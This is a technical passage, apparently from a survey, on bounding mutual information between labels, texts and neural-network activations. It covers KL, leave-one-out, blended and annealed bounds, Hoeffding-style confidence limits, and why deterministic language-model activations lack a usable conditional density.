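**Nested estimators.** The same problem comes up in Bayesian experimental design, where a scientist wants to choose the experiment whose outcome y reveals the most about an unknown quantity x. A model of the experiment gives p(y|x), and I(X;Y) measures the value of a design. The standard estimator simulates an x and a y, then draws M fresh values of x to approximate p(y). It is called nested because it averages the logarithm of another average. The inner draws are independent of the simulated pair, so the estimator's expected value is the leave-one-out bound with K = M + 1.

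Foster and others also use a refinement that needs fewer samples. They draw the inner x's from a proposal r(x|y) that favours values likely to have produced y, rather than from p(x), and correct for this by weighting each conditional by p(x)/r(x|y). The weighted average still equals p(y) in expectation, so Jensen's inequality still gives an upper bound. If r were the true p(x|y), every weighted term would equal p(y), and a single draw would make the bound exact. A probe-like model that guesses x from y can therefore tighten the upper bound while keeping it valid, as long as it gives some probability to every x that could have produced y. But this requires evaluating p(x), which is easy for a prior that the scientist wrote down and hard for texts.

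**Pairwise distances.** Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017) avoid sampling y altogether. Suppose X takes a finite number of values with probabilities w_i, and write p_i for the conditional density p(y|x_i). Their upper bound needs only the divergences between pairs of conditionals:

I(X;Y) ≤ −Σ_i w_i log Σ_j w_j exp(−KL(p_i || p_j))

The proof again uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the exponents, so replacing each log ratio log(p_j/p_i) by its average, −KL(p_i || p_j), can only lower the average logarithm. The logarithm has a minus sign in front, so the result is an upper bound. Replacing the KL divergence by the Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(p_i p_j) dy, in the same formula gives a lower bound.

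Both distances have closed forms for Gaussians. In the label example the KL divergence between the two bell curves is 2·SNR nats and the Bhattacharyya distance is SNR/2 nats. At SNR 1 the bounds are

upper: −ln[(1 + e^(−2))/2] = 0.566 nats = 0.82 bits

lower: −ln[(1 + e^(−0.5))/2] = 0.219 nats = 0.32 bits

At SNR 4, the lower and upper bounds are 0.82 and 0.9995 bits, and the true value is 0.913. The upper bound cannot exceed the entropy of X because the inner sum includes the term j = i, whose distance is zero. For a one-bit label, the upper bound therefore stays below 1 bit at any SNR, unlike the moment-matched Gaussian and leave-one-out bounds.

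This limit can cause an error when X has far more values than we have samples. If we treat the N points of a dataset as all the possible values of X, each with probability 1/N, the pairwise formula bounds the information about which of the N points we picked, which is at most log N. By the guessing-game argument, this information is on average less than the information about X in the whole population, so an upper bound on it need not be an upper bound on I(X;Y). With 128 points, the formula gives at most 7 bits, even if the true information is 10 nats (14.4 bits). Leave-one-out avoids this error because it removes each point's own conditional from the mixture.

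### When X is a label, sum over its values

All of these methods approximate an average over x that is too long to compute. For a concept label C with few values and known class-conditional densities, it is a short sum:

p(a) = Σ_c p(c) p(a|c)

The log ratio is then exact, so the average of log [p(a|c)/p(a)] over samples estimates I(C;A) itself, with only sampling error. In the label example at SNR 1, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.81 bits, so 10,000 samples estimate the true value of 0.486 bits with a standard error of 0.008. Leave-one-out would add noise by using a random batch of conditionals to approximate p(a), which is a sum of only two terms here.

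*On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) uses the same sum in the other direction. The entropy of a mixture exceeds the average entropy of its components by exactly I(C;A), the information that a sample gives about the component it came from. Since I(C;A) lies between 0 and H(C), the paper obtains a lower and an upper bound on the mixture's entropy. Here we want I(C;A) itself, and we can compute it without either bound if we can evaluate all the components.

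Known class-conditional densities also solve the problem with probes. By Bayes' rule,

p(c|a) = p(c) p(a|c) / p(a)

which is the best possible probe, with no training and no gap. The information is H(C) minus the average entropy of these label probabilities. For a binary label, each term in that average is between 0 and 1 bit, so no rare sample can shift the estimate by 289 bits, as one could in the leave-one-out example.

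The exact sum needs p(a|c), the density of the activation given the label. If a network adds Gaussian noise to its activations, we know p(a|t), the density given the text. But p(a|c) is an average over all texts with label c, which has no closed form either. If we replaced it with an average over sampled texts, the numerator would be approximate as well as the denominator, and errors in the numerator push the estimate down. We can still use the leave-one-out bound with the text as X. This gives an upper bound on I(T;A), and therefore on the information about any label that depends only on the text, but I(T;A) can be many times larger than the label's entropy.

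## Interpolated bounds

The leave-one-out bound fails when no other sample in the batch could have produced y, and the KL bound fails when q has the wrong shape. An interpolated bound puts a mixture of the marginals from both bounds in the denominator, so that each compensates where the other is poor. The best-known interpolated bound, from Poole and colleagues, is a lower bound on mutual information. An upper bound with a similar denominator also exists but needs a different proof.

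### The interpolated lower bound

It is easiest to start from the KL bound R, which is too high by the average of log [p(y)/q(y)]. For any positive z, log z is at most z − 1, so this excess is at most E[p(y)/q(y)] − 1. Subtracting that amount from R gives a lower bound, in nats:

I(X;Y) ≥ R + 1 − E[p(y)/q(y)]

The unknown p(y) still appears, but now outside any logarithm, so we can replace it with p(y|x′), where x′ is a fresh draw independent of y, without changing the average. The correction therefore has none of the leave-one-out bound's bias.

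In the noisy coin example with the 70/30 marginal, R is 0.657 bits and the correction is −0.275 bits, so the lower bound is 0.382 bits. The true value of 0.531 bits lies between this lower bound and the upper bound R, though both use the same wrong q. The lower bound also holds when q does not sum to 1. With weight 1 on each of the coin's two reports, the KL formula gave an impossible −0.469 bits, while the corrected formula gives a loose but valid bound of 0.252 bits.

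This corrected KL bound is a special case of the NWJ bound, which Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan published in 2010. In the general version, a critic must learn the whole ratio p(y|x)/p(y) from samples. When the conditional is known, only q(y) is left to learn, and Y often has far fewer dimensions than X.

The interpolated bound replaces q with a mixture. Draw K values of x, let m(y) be the average of their conditionals, and choose a weight α between 0 and 1:

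d(y) = α m(y) + (1 − α) q(y)

I(X;Y) ≥ 1 + E[log p(y|x₁)/d(y)] − E′[p(y|x₁)/d(y)]

In the average E, y comes from x₁, while in E′ it is independent of all K values of x. Poole and colleagues estimate E′ by holding out one element of the batch. The formula is the corrected KL bound at α = 0. At α = 1 it is InfoNCE, because all K values of x then play the same role in E′, their ratios to m average exactly 1, and the two constants cancel. If the conditional is unknown, a learned critic e^f(x,y) replaces p(y|x) throughout, and both the critic and q need training.

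The weight α controls the tradeoff between bias and variance. By the same argument that limits InfoNCE to log K, the log ratio cannot exceed log(K/α). With a batch of 64, InfoNCE is limited to 4.2 nats, while α = 0.01 raises the limit to 8.8. Poole and colleagues give log(K/α) as the limit of the whole bound, but the formula can be up to 1 nat higher, because when the information is very large the subtracted average can approach zero and leave the leading 1 uncancelled. A small α increases the variance. At α = 0 with the best possible critic, the estimator is unbiased, but E′ then depends on rare draws in which an unrelated x happens to explain y very well.

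Poole and colleagues tested the trade on their correlated Gaussian vectors, raising the correlation in steps during training. In a harder version they multiplied y by a random matrix and cubed every coordinate. That transformation is invertible, so the information stays the same, but a critic has a more complicated relationship to learn. With a batch of 64, NWJ was noisy, InfoNCE levelled off, and the best estimates on the cubic task came from α = 0.01. They then tuned every method separately, including its batch size. At a true value of 10 nats, these were the results with learned critics:

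| Task | Interpolated | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Cubic | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 |

With the true conditional on the Gaussian task, the corrected KL bound matched the true values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats to one decimal place. This is a favourable test, since the marginal of Y is a plain 20-dimensional Gaussian, which is easy for q to learn. Two other ways of interpolating, averaging the two end bounds and using the product m^α q^(1−α) as the denominator, did not reduce bias or variance as well.

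### A blended upper bound

For an upper bound, we take the leave-one-out mixture q_i, which omits sample i's own conditional, and blend it with a fixed density q:

b_i(y) = α q_i(y) + (1 − α) q(y)

Both parts integrate to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so b_i is a normalised density. Neither part depends on x_i, so the derivation of the KL bound goes through as before:

I(X;Y) ≤ B = E[(1/K) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i)/b_i(y_i)]

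Poole and colleagues do not state this bound, which is derived from their leave-one-out argument. Replacing q_i with the full batch average m would lose the guarantee.

Write L for the leave-one-out bound. The logarithm is concave, so the log of the blend is at least the weighted average of the two logs, which gives

B ≤ αL + (1 − α)R

The blend is therefore never worse than averaging the two bounds. (The product q_i^α q^(1−α) would give exactly that average.) The blend is also at least as large as each of its parts, b_i ≥ (1 − α)q and b_i ≥ αq_i, and so

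B ≤ R + log 1/(1 − α) and B ≤ L + log 1/α

An equal blend is at most 1 bit higher than the better of the two bounds, even if we do not know in advance which one is better.

In the label example at SNR 1, with a batch of two, L is 1.443 bits and R with the moment-matched Gaussian is 0.500 bits. The equal blend is at most their average, 0.97 bits, and numerical integration gives 0.61 bits. The Gaussian alone gives a tighter bound here because it almost matches the true marginal at this noise level, and blending in a two-sample mixture makes the match worse.

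The blend is more useful at SNR 100. With a batch of 11, all the other samples had the opposite label in about one case in a thousand, and the leave-one-out log ratio in those cases averaged 289 bits. Giving the mixture a weight of 0.9 and the Gaussian 0.1 reduces that average to 6.7 bits. The bound falls from 1.36 bits to about 1.2, compared with 3.33 for the Gaussian alone. That is still above the label's 1 bit of entropy, so the main improvement is in reliability. An average over a few hundred samples no longer depends on whether one of the rare cases occurred.

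We have to fix α before looking at the evaluation samples, or choose it on separate ones. Picking the α that gives the lowest value on the evaluation samples can make the estimated bound fall below the true mutual information.

Statisticians call the same trick defensive importance sampling. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another, called the proposal. If the proposal gives too little probability to some region, a few weights become enormous. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proves error bounds for a learned proposal mixed with a fixed density that is positive everywhere, a remedy it credits to Owen and Zhou (2000).

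Blending cannot help if both parts are poor. When Y carries 30 nats of information about X, almost no x in any batch of feasible size could have produced a given y, and a simple q may be off by hundreds of nats.

### Importance-weighted and annealed bounds

When the conditional p(y|x) is known, the only hard term in I(X;Y) = E[log p(y|x)] − E[log p(y)] is log p(y). The nested estimator from experimental design approximates it with weighted draws from a proposal r(x|y). *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this importance-weighted family connects most of the known bounds. Using p(x) as the proposal gives the InfoNCE and leave-one-out pair. The number of draws required grows exponentially with the divergence from r(x|y) to the true p(x|y), and when r = p(x), the average divergence is I(X;Y).

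Annealed importance sampling, which Neal introduced in 2001, avoids covering that distance in one jump. It passes through a series of intermediate distributions,

π_t(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)^β_t

where β_t rises from 0 to 1 in T steps. At β = 0 this is p(x), and at β = 1 it is p(x|y). We draw x₀ from p(x) and then, at each step, nudge x with random moves that leave the current intermediate distribution unchanged (Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC). Along the way we add up

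log w = Σ_t (β_t − β_{t−1}) log p(y|x_{t−1})

The weight w averages to p(y), so by Jensen's inequality the average of log w is at most log p(y), and E[log p(y|x)] − E[log w] is an upper bound on I(X;Y). With T = 1 there are no intermediate steps and the bound is CLUB. For a lower bound, we run the chain backwards from the x that produced y. That x is an exact draw from p(x|y), and we already have it because we sampled the pair together.

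Brekelmans and colleagues prove how fast the two bounds close in. If the β's are evenly spaced and each move gives a fresh draw from its intermediate distribution, the distance between them is

(1/T) × [KL(p(x|y) || p(x)) + KL(p(x) || p(x|y))]

Averaged over y, the sum in brackets equals the CLUB value. In the label example at SNR 1, that value is 1.443 bits, so the distance is 0.144 bits after ten steps and 0.014 after a hundred. For the correlated Gaussians at 10 nats, CLUB is about 34 nats, and a hundred steps would reduce the distance to 0.34, whereas a plain mixture needs about 22,000 samples. Real MCMC moves are less effective than fresh draws, so the bounds are looser but still valid.

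The paper tested this on image generators trained on MNIST. A generator turns a random code X into an image Y, so p(x) and p(y|x) both have formulas. The table gives the lower and upper bounds in nats for a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a 10-dimensional code and a generative adversarial network (GAN) with a 100-dimensional code.

| Method | VAE, 10 dimensions | GAN, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
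| 1,000 draws from p(x) | 6.91 to 1,197.75 | 6.91 to 494.73 |
| 1 million draws from p(x) | 13.82 to 376.89 | 13.82 to 114.01 |
| 1 million draws from a learned Gaussian proposal | 34.10 to 34.22 | 16.98 to 58.04 |
| Annealing from p(x), 500 steps | 34.05 to 39.09 | 25.86 to 27.55 |
| Annealing from p(x), 30,000 steps | 34.21 to 34.21 | 26.47 to 26.52 |

The upper end of the top row is the leave-one-out bound with a batch of 1,001, and for the VAE it is 35 times too high. A learned proposal fixes this for the VAE, where a Gaussian guess at the code is nearly right, but helps much less for the GAN. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, annealing with 100,000 steps put the information in a GAN with a 100-dimensional code between about 480 and 488 nats. The importance-weighted lower bound would need at least e^460 samples to reach values that high.

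Adding intermediate steps takes more time because they have to run one after another. Extra chains can run in parallel, but they usually improve the bound only logarithmically. Brekelmans and colleagues recommend running as many chains as the hardware allows and using the remaining compute for intermediate steps.

The annealed upper bound requires evaluating p(y|x) at any pair of points, and the paper also assumes a computable p(x). If the chain starts from p(x), that density cancels out of the weights, but ordinary MCMC moves still require comparing p(x) at the old and new points. One could avoid this by proposing fresh samples of x and accepting or rejecting them on p(y|x) alone. When the mutual information is high, though, nearly every proposal would be rejected, and the computation would again grow exponentially with it.

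If we know p(x) but can only sample from p(y|x), as with many scientific simulators, the paper's methods give only lower bounds. The best of these, which learns a critic and then anneals, was 11% below the true value for a VAE and 24% below for a GAN, both with 20-dimensional codes. The opposite case is more relevant to activations. With real data as X and a noisy code as Y, we know p(y|x), but p(x), the density of the data, has no formula. The paper states that its methods cannot directly estimate the information in this case. The KL, leave-one-out and blended bounds still work because they need only samples from p(x).

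*Estimators of Entropy and Information via Inference in Probabilistic Models* (2022) gives similar upper and lower bounds on entropies when the joint density is computable. It also uses Markov's inequality to limit overestimates of log p(y), which are the unsafe errors. Because a weight averages to p(y), its logarithm exceeds log p(y) by 5 nats or more at most 0.7% of the time.

### Recent work

Work on experimental design still uses the simpler bracket. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a policy that chooses each experiment based on earlier results, with the goal of maximizing the information that the whole sequence gives about the unknown parameters. The training objective is an InfoNCE-type lower bound that uses extra parameter values drawn from the prior. In evaluation, the paper uses the matching nested upper bound to check that the lower bound is tight. If the two are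 far apart, one cannot tell which is loose without a larger sample or a method such as annealing.

Intermediate distributions have also been used where no density is known. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators that train a chain of classifiers along a path from the joint distribution of X and Y to the distribution in which they are independent. According to recent work it cites, classifier-based estimators can overcome their limits at high information only in this way, which takes more computation. The paper also covers diffusion-based estimators, which learn how two noisy processes differ and do not have the same ceiling. No method performed best in every case in its benchmark. These estimators can be accurate, but their networks learn from samples and can err in either direction, so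 a low estimate does not guarantee that the information is low.

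## From an expectation to a figure with stated confidence

The KL, leave-one-out and blended bounds hold for population averages. In practice we compute an average over a finite sample, which can fall below the true information even when the bound is valid. In the label example at SNR 1, the true information is 0.486 bits, but about one in ten averages of 100 exact log ratios is below 0.38 bits. Poole and colleagues assume unlimited data and no overfitting, and leave finite samples to future work.

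To claim an upper bound from data, we need an upper confidence limit, a number computed from the sample that is at least as large as the true value in, say, 95% of the samples we could have drawn. A common method is to add 1.645 standard errors to the sample mean. This works when the sample contains typical examples of the largest values, but samples of log ratios often don't contain them.

### Long tails

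The log ratio log p(y|x)/q(y) is large wherever q gives y much less probability than p(y|x) does. If q is Gaussian, its log density falls with the square of the distance from its centre and is 50 nats below its peak at ten standard deviations, so the log ratio may have no upper bound.

Rare large values matter because a sample can miss them. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that an event with probability 1/N fails to appear in N independent samples at least a quarter of the time, and about 37% of the time when N is large. Suppose one pair in 10,000 has a log ratio of 5,000 bits and all the others have zero. The true mean is 0.5 bits, but 37% of samples of 10,000 pairs have a mean of exactly zero.

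Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a confidence interval for the mean of a completely arbitrary distribution cannot be useful, so every method needs an assumption about the tail. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that one must know in advance a bound on some moment, such as the variance. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual assumptions as a known range, a known bound on the variance, or a condition on the tail.

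*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) concludes that samples cannot give any non-trivial bound on mutual information itself without outside knowledge of how regular the distribution is. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals without this knowledge when both variables have a known, finite set of values, but activations do not have such a set. A known conditional density can supply the knowledge, because its formula sometimes lets us prove a limit on the log ratio.

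### Fitting q on separate data

The proof of the KL bound treats q as a fixed density. If we fit q to the same samples we use for the estimate, q also fits their random variation, which makes the average log ratio too low.

Fitting q and evaluating the bound on the same samples can cause a large error. Suppose Y is pure standard normal noise in 768 dimensions, so the true information is zero. We take 7,200 samples, the size of the training sets that Avitan and colleagues used, and fit a Gaussian q with the samples' mean and covariance. On those same samples, the KL formula gives about −21 nats on average, which cannot be an upper bound because mutual information is never negative. On fresh samples, the same q gives about +25 nats, which is very loose but above the true value.

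The remedy is to split the data, fit q on one part and estimate the bound on the other. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the same split in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for putting error margins around predictions. They use half of the data to fit a model and the other half to set the margin, and the guarantee holds even if the model is very poor. Similarly, a poor q loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

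McAllester and Stratos describe a bound, based on PAC-Bayes theory, that allows the same data to be used for both purposes instead of splitting it, if the log loss has a known limit. The bound adds a penalty that grows with the distance that training moved the parameters of q. The version they write out also multiplies the cross-entropy of q by 10/9. Noise in 768 dimensions with unit variance has an entropy of about 1,090 nats, so that factor alone would add about 121 nats. A different setting makes the factor smaller and the penalty larger.

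### A balanced label with known class densities

If we know both class-conditional densities of a balanced binary label, we can compute p(a) exactly as their average. Half of p(a|c) is one of the two terms in that average, so p(a) ≥ p(a|c)/2. The ratio p(a|c)/p(a) is therefore at most 2, and the log ratio is at most 1 bit for every activation. (For a label value with frequency p(c) the limit is log 1/p(c), or 3.3 bits for a value that occurs 10% of the time.)

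The log ratio has no lower limit. At SNR 1, a sample three standard deviations from its own class mean, towards the other class, has a log ratio of −4.8 bits. A few such samples can pull the average below the true value.

We can deal with this by clipping, which means replacing every value below −1 with −1. Clipping can only raise the mean, so the mean of the clipped values is still an upper bound on the information. All of them now lie between −1 and 1, and we can apply an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent values in a range of width w, the probability is at most δ that the sample mean falls below the true mean by more than

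w √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With w = 2 bits, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.024 bits, so the sample mean of the clipped values plus 0.024 is a 95% upper confidence limit. This limit requires independent samples and known densities, but the densities can have any shape.

Clipping also raises the bound. At SNR 1 it affects about 6% of the samples and raises the mean from 0.486 to 0.550 bits. At SNR 0.1 it adds only about 0.005 bits. With a floor of −3 instead of −1, the increase at SNR 1 is about 0.008 bits, but the range is wider and the margin becomes 0.049. We must choose the floor before we look at the evaluation samples.

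Subtracting the average entropy of the exact label probabilities from 1 bit gives a tighter limit. The terms in this formula lie between 0 and 1 bit, so we don't need to clip them, and the margin halves to 0.012 bits. Clipping is still useful for bounds with an approximate marginal, which do not have this form.

Even these small margins matter for erasure. If an eraser has removed all the information and the estimate is zero, a margin of 0.024 bits means we can guarantee only that no predictor is right more than about 59% of the time, and a margin of 0.012 bits lowers that limit to about 56.5%. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 15,000 samples with the entropy formula and 60,000 with clipping.

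Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, so it is conservative when most of them lie close together. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* describes Austern and Mackey's (2022) method for bounded values, which also uses the variance. If the variance is unknown, the method first computes a confidence interval for it. At SNR 1, the normal approximation with the known standard deviation would give a margin of 0.013 bits for the unclipped log ratios, but no finite-sample guarantee.

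McAllester and Stratos proved that a lower confidence limit on mutual information that is valid for every distribution will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, where N is the number of samples, however large the true information is. For 10,000 samples, that is about 23 nats. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extends the result to other measures of dependence. Both results concern lower limits, so an upper limit can still tighten at the usual rate of 1/√N when the quantity we average is fixed and bounded.

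### Gaussian noise around a bounded mean

The second guarantee needs no sampling. Suppose Y is a vector m(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the length of m(x) is never more than r. We choose q = N(0, σ²I), which has the same spread as the noise. The Gaussian KL formula then reduces to the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ², so for every input

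KL(p(y|x) || q) = |m(x)|² / (2σ²) ≤ r² / (2σ²) nats

An average cannot exceed a limit that holds for every term, so I(X;Y) ≤ r²/(2σ²). This limit doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs or the number of dimensions. It needs no confidence level because we did not estimate anything.

In the label example, this is the earlier figure of 0.72 bits at SNR 1. For a one-bit label, the limit is below 1 bit only if σ is more than 0.85r. To bring it down to 0.1 bits, σ must be about 2.7r, so the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation larger than the length of the longest signal vector.

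A slightly wider q gives a better limit. With variance σ² + r²/d in each of the d coordinates, the limit becomes

(d/2) ln(1 + r²/(dσ²)) nats

In one dimension at SNR 1, this is 0.5 bits instead of 0.72. In 768 dimensions with r = σ, the two bounds are nearly identical.

The value r must be a true upper limit on vector length. The largest length in a sample of 10,000 doesn't qualify, because a longer vector may appear later. One can enforce the limit by shortening any vector longer than r before adding the noise.

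If most inputs have vectors much shorter than r, a small amount of sampling tightens the bound. We average |m(x)|²/(2σ²) over fresh inputs, without drawing any noise. Each value lies between 0 and r²/(2σ²), so with 10,000 inputs Hoeffding's margin is 1.2% of that range. For example, if σ = r and every vector has length r/2, the average is 0.125 nats and the margin is 0.006 nats, which gives a bound of 0.19 bits, compared with 0.72 bits without sampling.

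*PAC Privacy* (2022), which adds noise to limit what an observer can infer about private data, obtains a tighter limit from the covariance of m(x). But we have to estimate that covariance from simulations. The paper's guarantee for this step again requires a known r and contains an unspecified constant, so we can't calculate the number of simulations directly from the theorem.

### When the log ratio has no ceiling

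Neither argument covers the plain leave-one-out bound, because Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit and the bound's log ratio has none. Clipping the log ratio from above would remove rare values like the 289-bit ones at SNR 100, but it is not allowed because it can lower the mean below the true information.

The samples in a batch also share their mixtures, so their log ratios are not independent, and only the batches are. Dividing 10,000 samples into batches of 128 gives 78 independent units, so even with a known range the margin would be about 14% of that range rather than 1.2%. Using a fixed reference set for the mixture solves this problem, because the evaluation pairs are then independent of each other and of the set.

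Blending can supply the missing ceiling. Suppose that the conditional is N(m, σ²) with |m| ≤ r, and that the Gaussian part of the blend is N(0, τ²) with τ larger than σ. The log ratio against that Gaussian is then at most

ln(τ/σ) + r² / (2(τ² − σ²)) nats

for every y. At SNR 100, with τ matched to the spread of Y, this is 4.05 bits. If the Gaussian has weight 0.1 in the blend, the ceiling rises by log 10, or 3.3 bits, to about 7.4. After clipping at −1, the range is 8.4 bits wide and 10,000 independent pairs give a margin of 0.10 bits. If τ equals σ there is no ceiling, so the Gaussian part must be wider than the noise.

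This takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, because the first term of the ceiling, ln(τ/σ), grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. *PAC Privacy* avoids sampling y. For each input, it computes the KL divergence from that input's conditional to a mixture built from other inputs, and averages these divergences over many rounds. If the vectors have length at most r, any two centres are at most 2r apart, so no divergence exceeds 2r²/σ² nats.

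The number of rounds depends heavily on that limit. With one input per round, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 nats, the paper's formula gives about 2,400 rounds for r = σ and about 24 million for r = 10σ. The divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no closed form, so computing it can introduce numerical error. The average of the divergences to the separate components has a closed form and is never smaller, so using it instead still gives a valid upper bound, though a looser one.

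### What a claimed upper bound should report

- The conditional density, and why its formula is exact.
- The marginal q, and which data determined its parameters. Those data must be separate from the evaluation samples.
- The number of independent units in the estimate, which may be batches rather than samples.
- The range or tail condition behind the margin, and whether the construction enforces it or someone read it off the data.
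- The sample average, the margin and the confidence level as separate figures, along with any clipping floor.
- How many bounds or settings were tried. To report the lowest of 20 at the same confidence, one divides δ by 20, which makes the Hoeffding margin 1.41 times as wide at the 95% level.
- The label's entropy, and the population of texts from which the samples came.

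## Why deterministic activations have no usable conditional density

Every upper bound so far uses a conditional density that we can compute at any point. When a network computes an activation A from a text T with concept label C, we might hope to know three conditionals.

| Conditional | Can we sample from it? | Can we evaluate it? | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation given text | Yes, by running the network | Yes, but it is a spike at one vector | An infinite bound, or one at least as large as the activation's entropy |
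| Activation given label | Yes, by running texts with that label | No | I(C;A) itself, if we had it |
| Label given activation | One label for each labelled text | No, a probe approximates it | A lower bound |

### Activation given text

A trained language model's forward pass normally has no randomness, so each layer's activation has only one possible value given the text. Any random choice of the next word happens after the activations are computed. Pimentel and colleagues write the conditional distribution of BERT's activation given the text as a function that is 1 at the vector BERT computes and 0 everywhere else.

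Given its input, a deterministic activation takes a single value with probability 1. The bounds with a continuous marginal need a conditional density, which spreads probability over a volume, and a single point has no volume. If we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the activation, and q is a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation τ, the KL bound contains the term ln(τ/σ) once for every coordinate. In 768 dimensions, each tenfold reduction in σ adds about 2,550 bits to the bound. At σ = 0 the bound is infinite for any density q.

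When inputs are continuous, the mutual information between input and activation can be infinite. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2019) explains that the entropy of a deterministic activation given a continuous input is minus infinity, so the mutual information is infinite whenever the activation's own entropy is finite. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the mutual information is infinite for some deterministic networks with injective activation functions, such as the sigmoid. It also proves that the mutual information can be finite for networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, under some continuous input distributions.

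An activation can carry at most the information that identifies its text, so I(T;A) ≤ H(T). Because text is discrete, the true mutual information is always finite, but the KL bound with a continuous q is infinite.

The sample-based bounds have the same problem. For a batch of two texts whose activations are a distance of 1 apart, the leave-one-out log ratio averages 1/(2σ²) nats, which is 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01. InfoNCE cannot exceed log K for a batch of K texts, and it reaches that limit when the noise is too small for any two activations in the batch to be confused. With 128 different texts, the lower bound approaches 7 bits as σ goes to 0, while the upper bound grows without limit.

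The pairwise-distance bound of Kolchinsky and Tracey stays finite because it cannot exceed the entropy of the list of texts. As σ shrinks, the bound approaches that entropy for any network that gives every text a different activation. For 7,200 equally weighted texts, the entropy is 12.8 bits.

We can also avoid the infinity by making q a discrete distribution over vectors. The numerator of the log ratio is then 1, and the bound is the average of −log q(a). This equals H(A) + KL(p(a) || q(a)), so it is at least H(A), which equals H(T) if no two texts share an activation.

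Any language model provides such a q, because we can give each activation the probability that the model assigns to its text. If the model's loss is 3 bits per token and the texts are 100 tokens long, the bound is 300 bits. This may be close to the true I(T;A), but it is too large to be useful for a one-bit label. The bound is also the same for every layer that keeps the texts distinct, so we can't use it to compare those layers.

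A q that ignores the texts gives a much looser bound. Suppose we store each of 768 coordinates to three decimal places and take q to be a standard normal distribution rounded to the same grid. For coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the bound is about 12 bits per coordinate, or 9,200 bits in total. Each further decimal place adds about 2,550 bits, although the texts are the same.

### Activation given label

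The class-conditional distribution p(a|c) is the one we would want, because the exact sum over labels would then give I(C;A) without any bound. The texts with label c have some distribution p(t|c), and the network carries it over to the activations:

p(a|c) = Σ p(t|c), summed over all texts t whose activation is a

We can draw a sample by picking a text with the label and running the network. But to evaluate the formula at a given vector, we would have to find every text that produces the vector and know how probable each one is among, say, all biographies of women, and nobody knows that distribution.

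Pimentel and colleagues point out that a finite vocabulary allows only countably many sentences, so the activation can take only countably many values, even though its space contains uncountably many points. The distribution p(a|c) is therefore a set of spikes, one for each possible activation, with no probability between them, so it isn't a density. If a new text has its own activation, its spike is at a point where we haven't seen one before.

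*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) encountered this problem when measuring how much information word vectors contain about grammatical attributes. The conditional entropy it needed depends on the distribution of vectors given an attribute value, which the paper describes as high-dimensional and poorly sampled in its data. It used a probe instead, which gives only a lower bound on the information.

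### Label given activation

The third conditional, p(c|a), is easier to write down. The label takes few values, so p(c|a) is a short list of probabilities that sum to 1, and spikes in the distribution of activations cause no difficulty. But we cannot estimate it by counting, because each activation typically comes with a single label. A probe instead estimates it by assuming that nearby activations have similar labels.

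A probe's score gives only a lower bound on I(C;A). For an upper bound we would need a lower bound on H(C|A), which means proving that no method of predicting C from A can do better than some level.

### The bounds solve a different problem

The KL, leave-one-out and blended bounds all avoid computing a marginal that is too hard to compute. If X is the concept label c, the marginal is only a short sum, but we don't know p(a|c), the conditional that the bounds require. If X is the text, we know the conditional exactly, but it is a point mass, so the bound is either infinite or hundreds of bits. We could fit a density to samples from p(a|c), but the result would no longer be guaranteed to be an upper bound.

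### Do different texts give different activations?

No valid upper bound can be lower than the true mutual information I(C;A), whose size depends on whether two different texts can have the same activation.

A network contains many steps that could discard information. Normalisation maps many vectors to one, and attention averages over many words. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for language models of the usual kind, different texts almost surely give different activations at the last token. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and the last token's activation is the one from which the model predicts what comes next.)

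The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which no position uses information from later ones. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum text length, and real-analytic components, meaning functions that a power series describes around every point. Training must start from weights drawn from a distribution with a density and run for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two texts collide is zero.

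The proof has three steps:

1. Fix two different texts, and let h be the squared distance between their last-token activations, as a function of the network's weights. Because h is real-analytic, either it is zero for all weights or the weights at which it is zero have no volume.
2. To exclude the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ in their last token or their length, the network can simply pass on the token's embedding and position. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can look almost entirely at that place. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the weights that cause any collision at all still have no volume, and random initialisation almost surely avoids them.
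3. A gradient descent step is a smooth map on the weights. Except on a set with no volume, it can stretch and bend a region but cannot flatten it, so training almost surely doesn't move the weights into the collision set.

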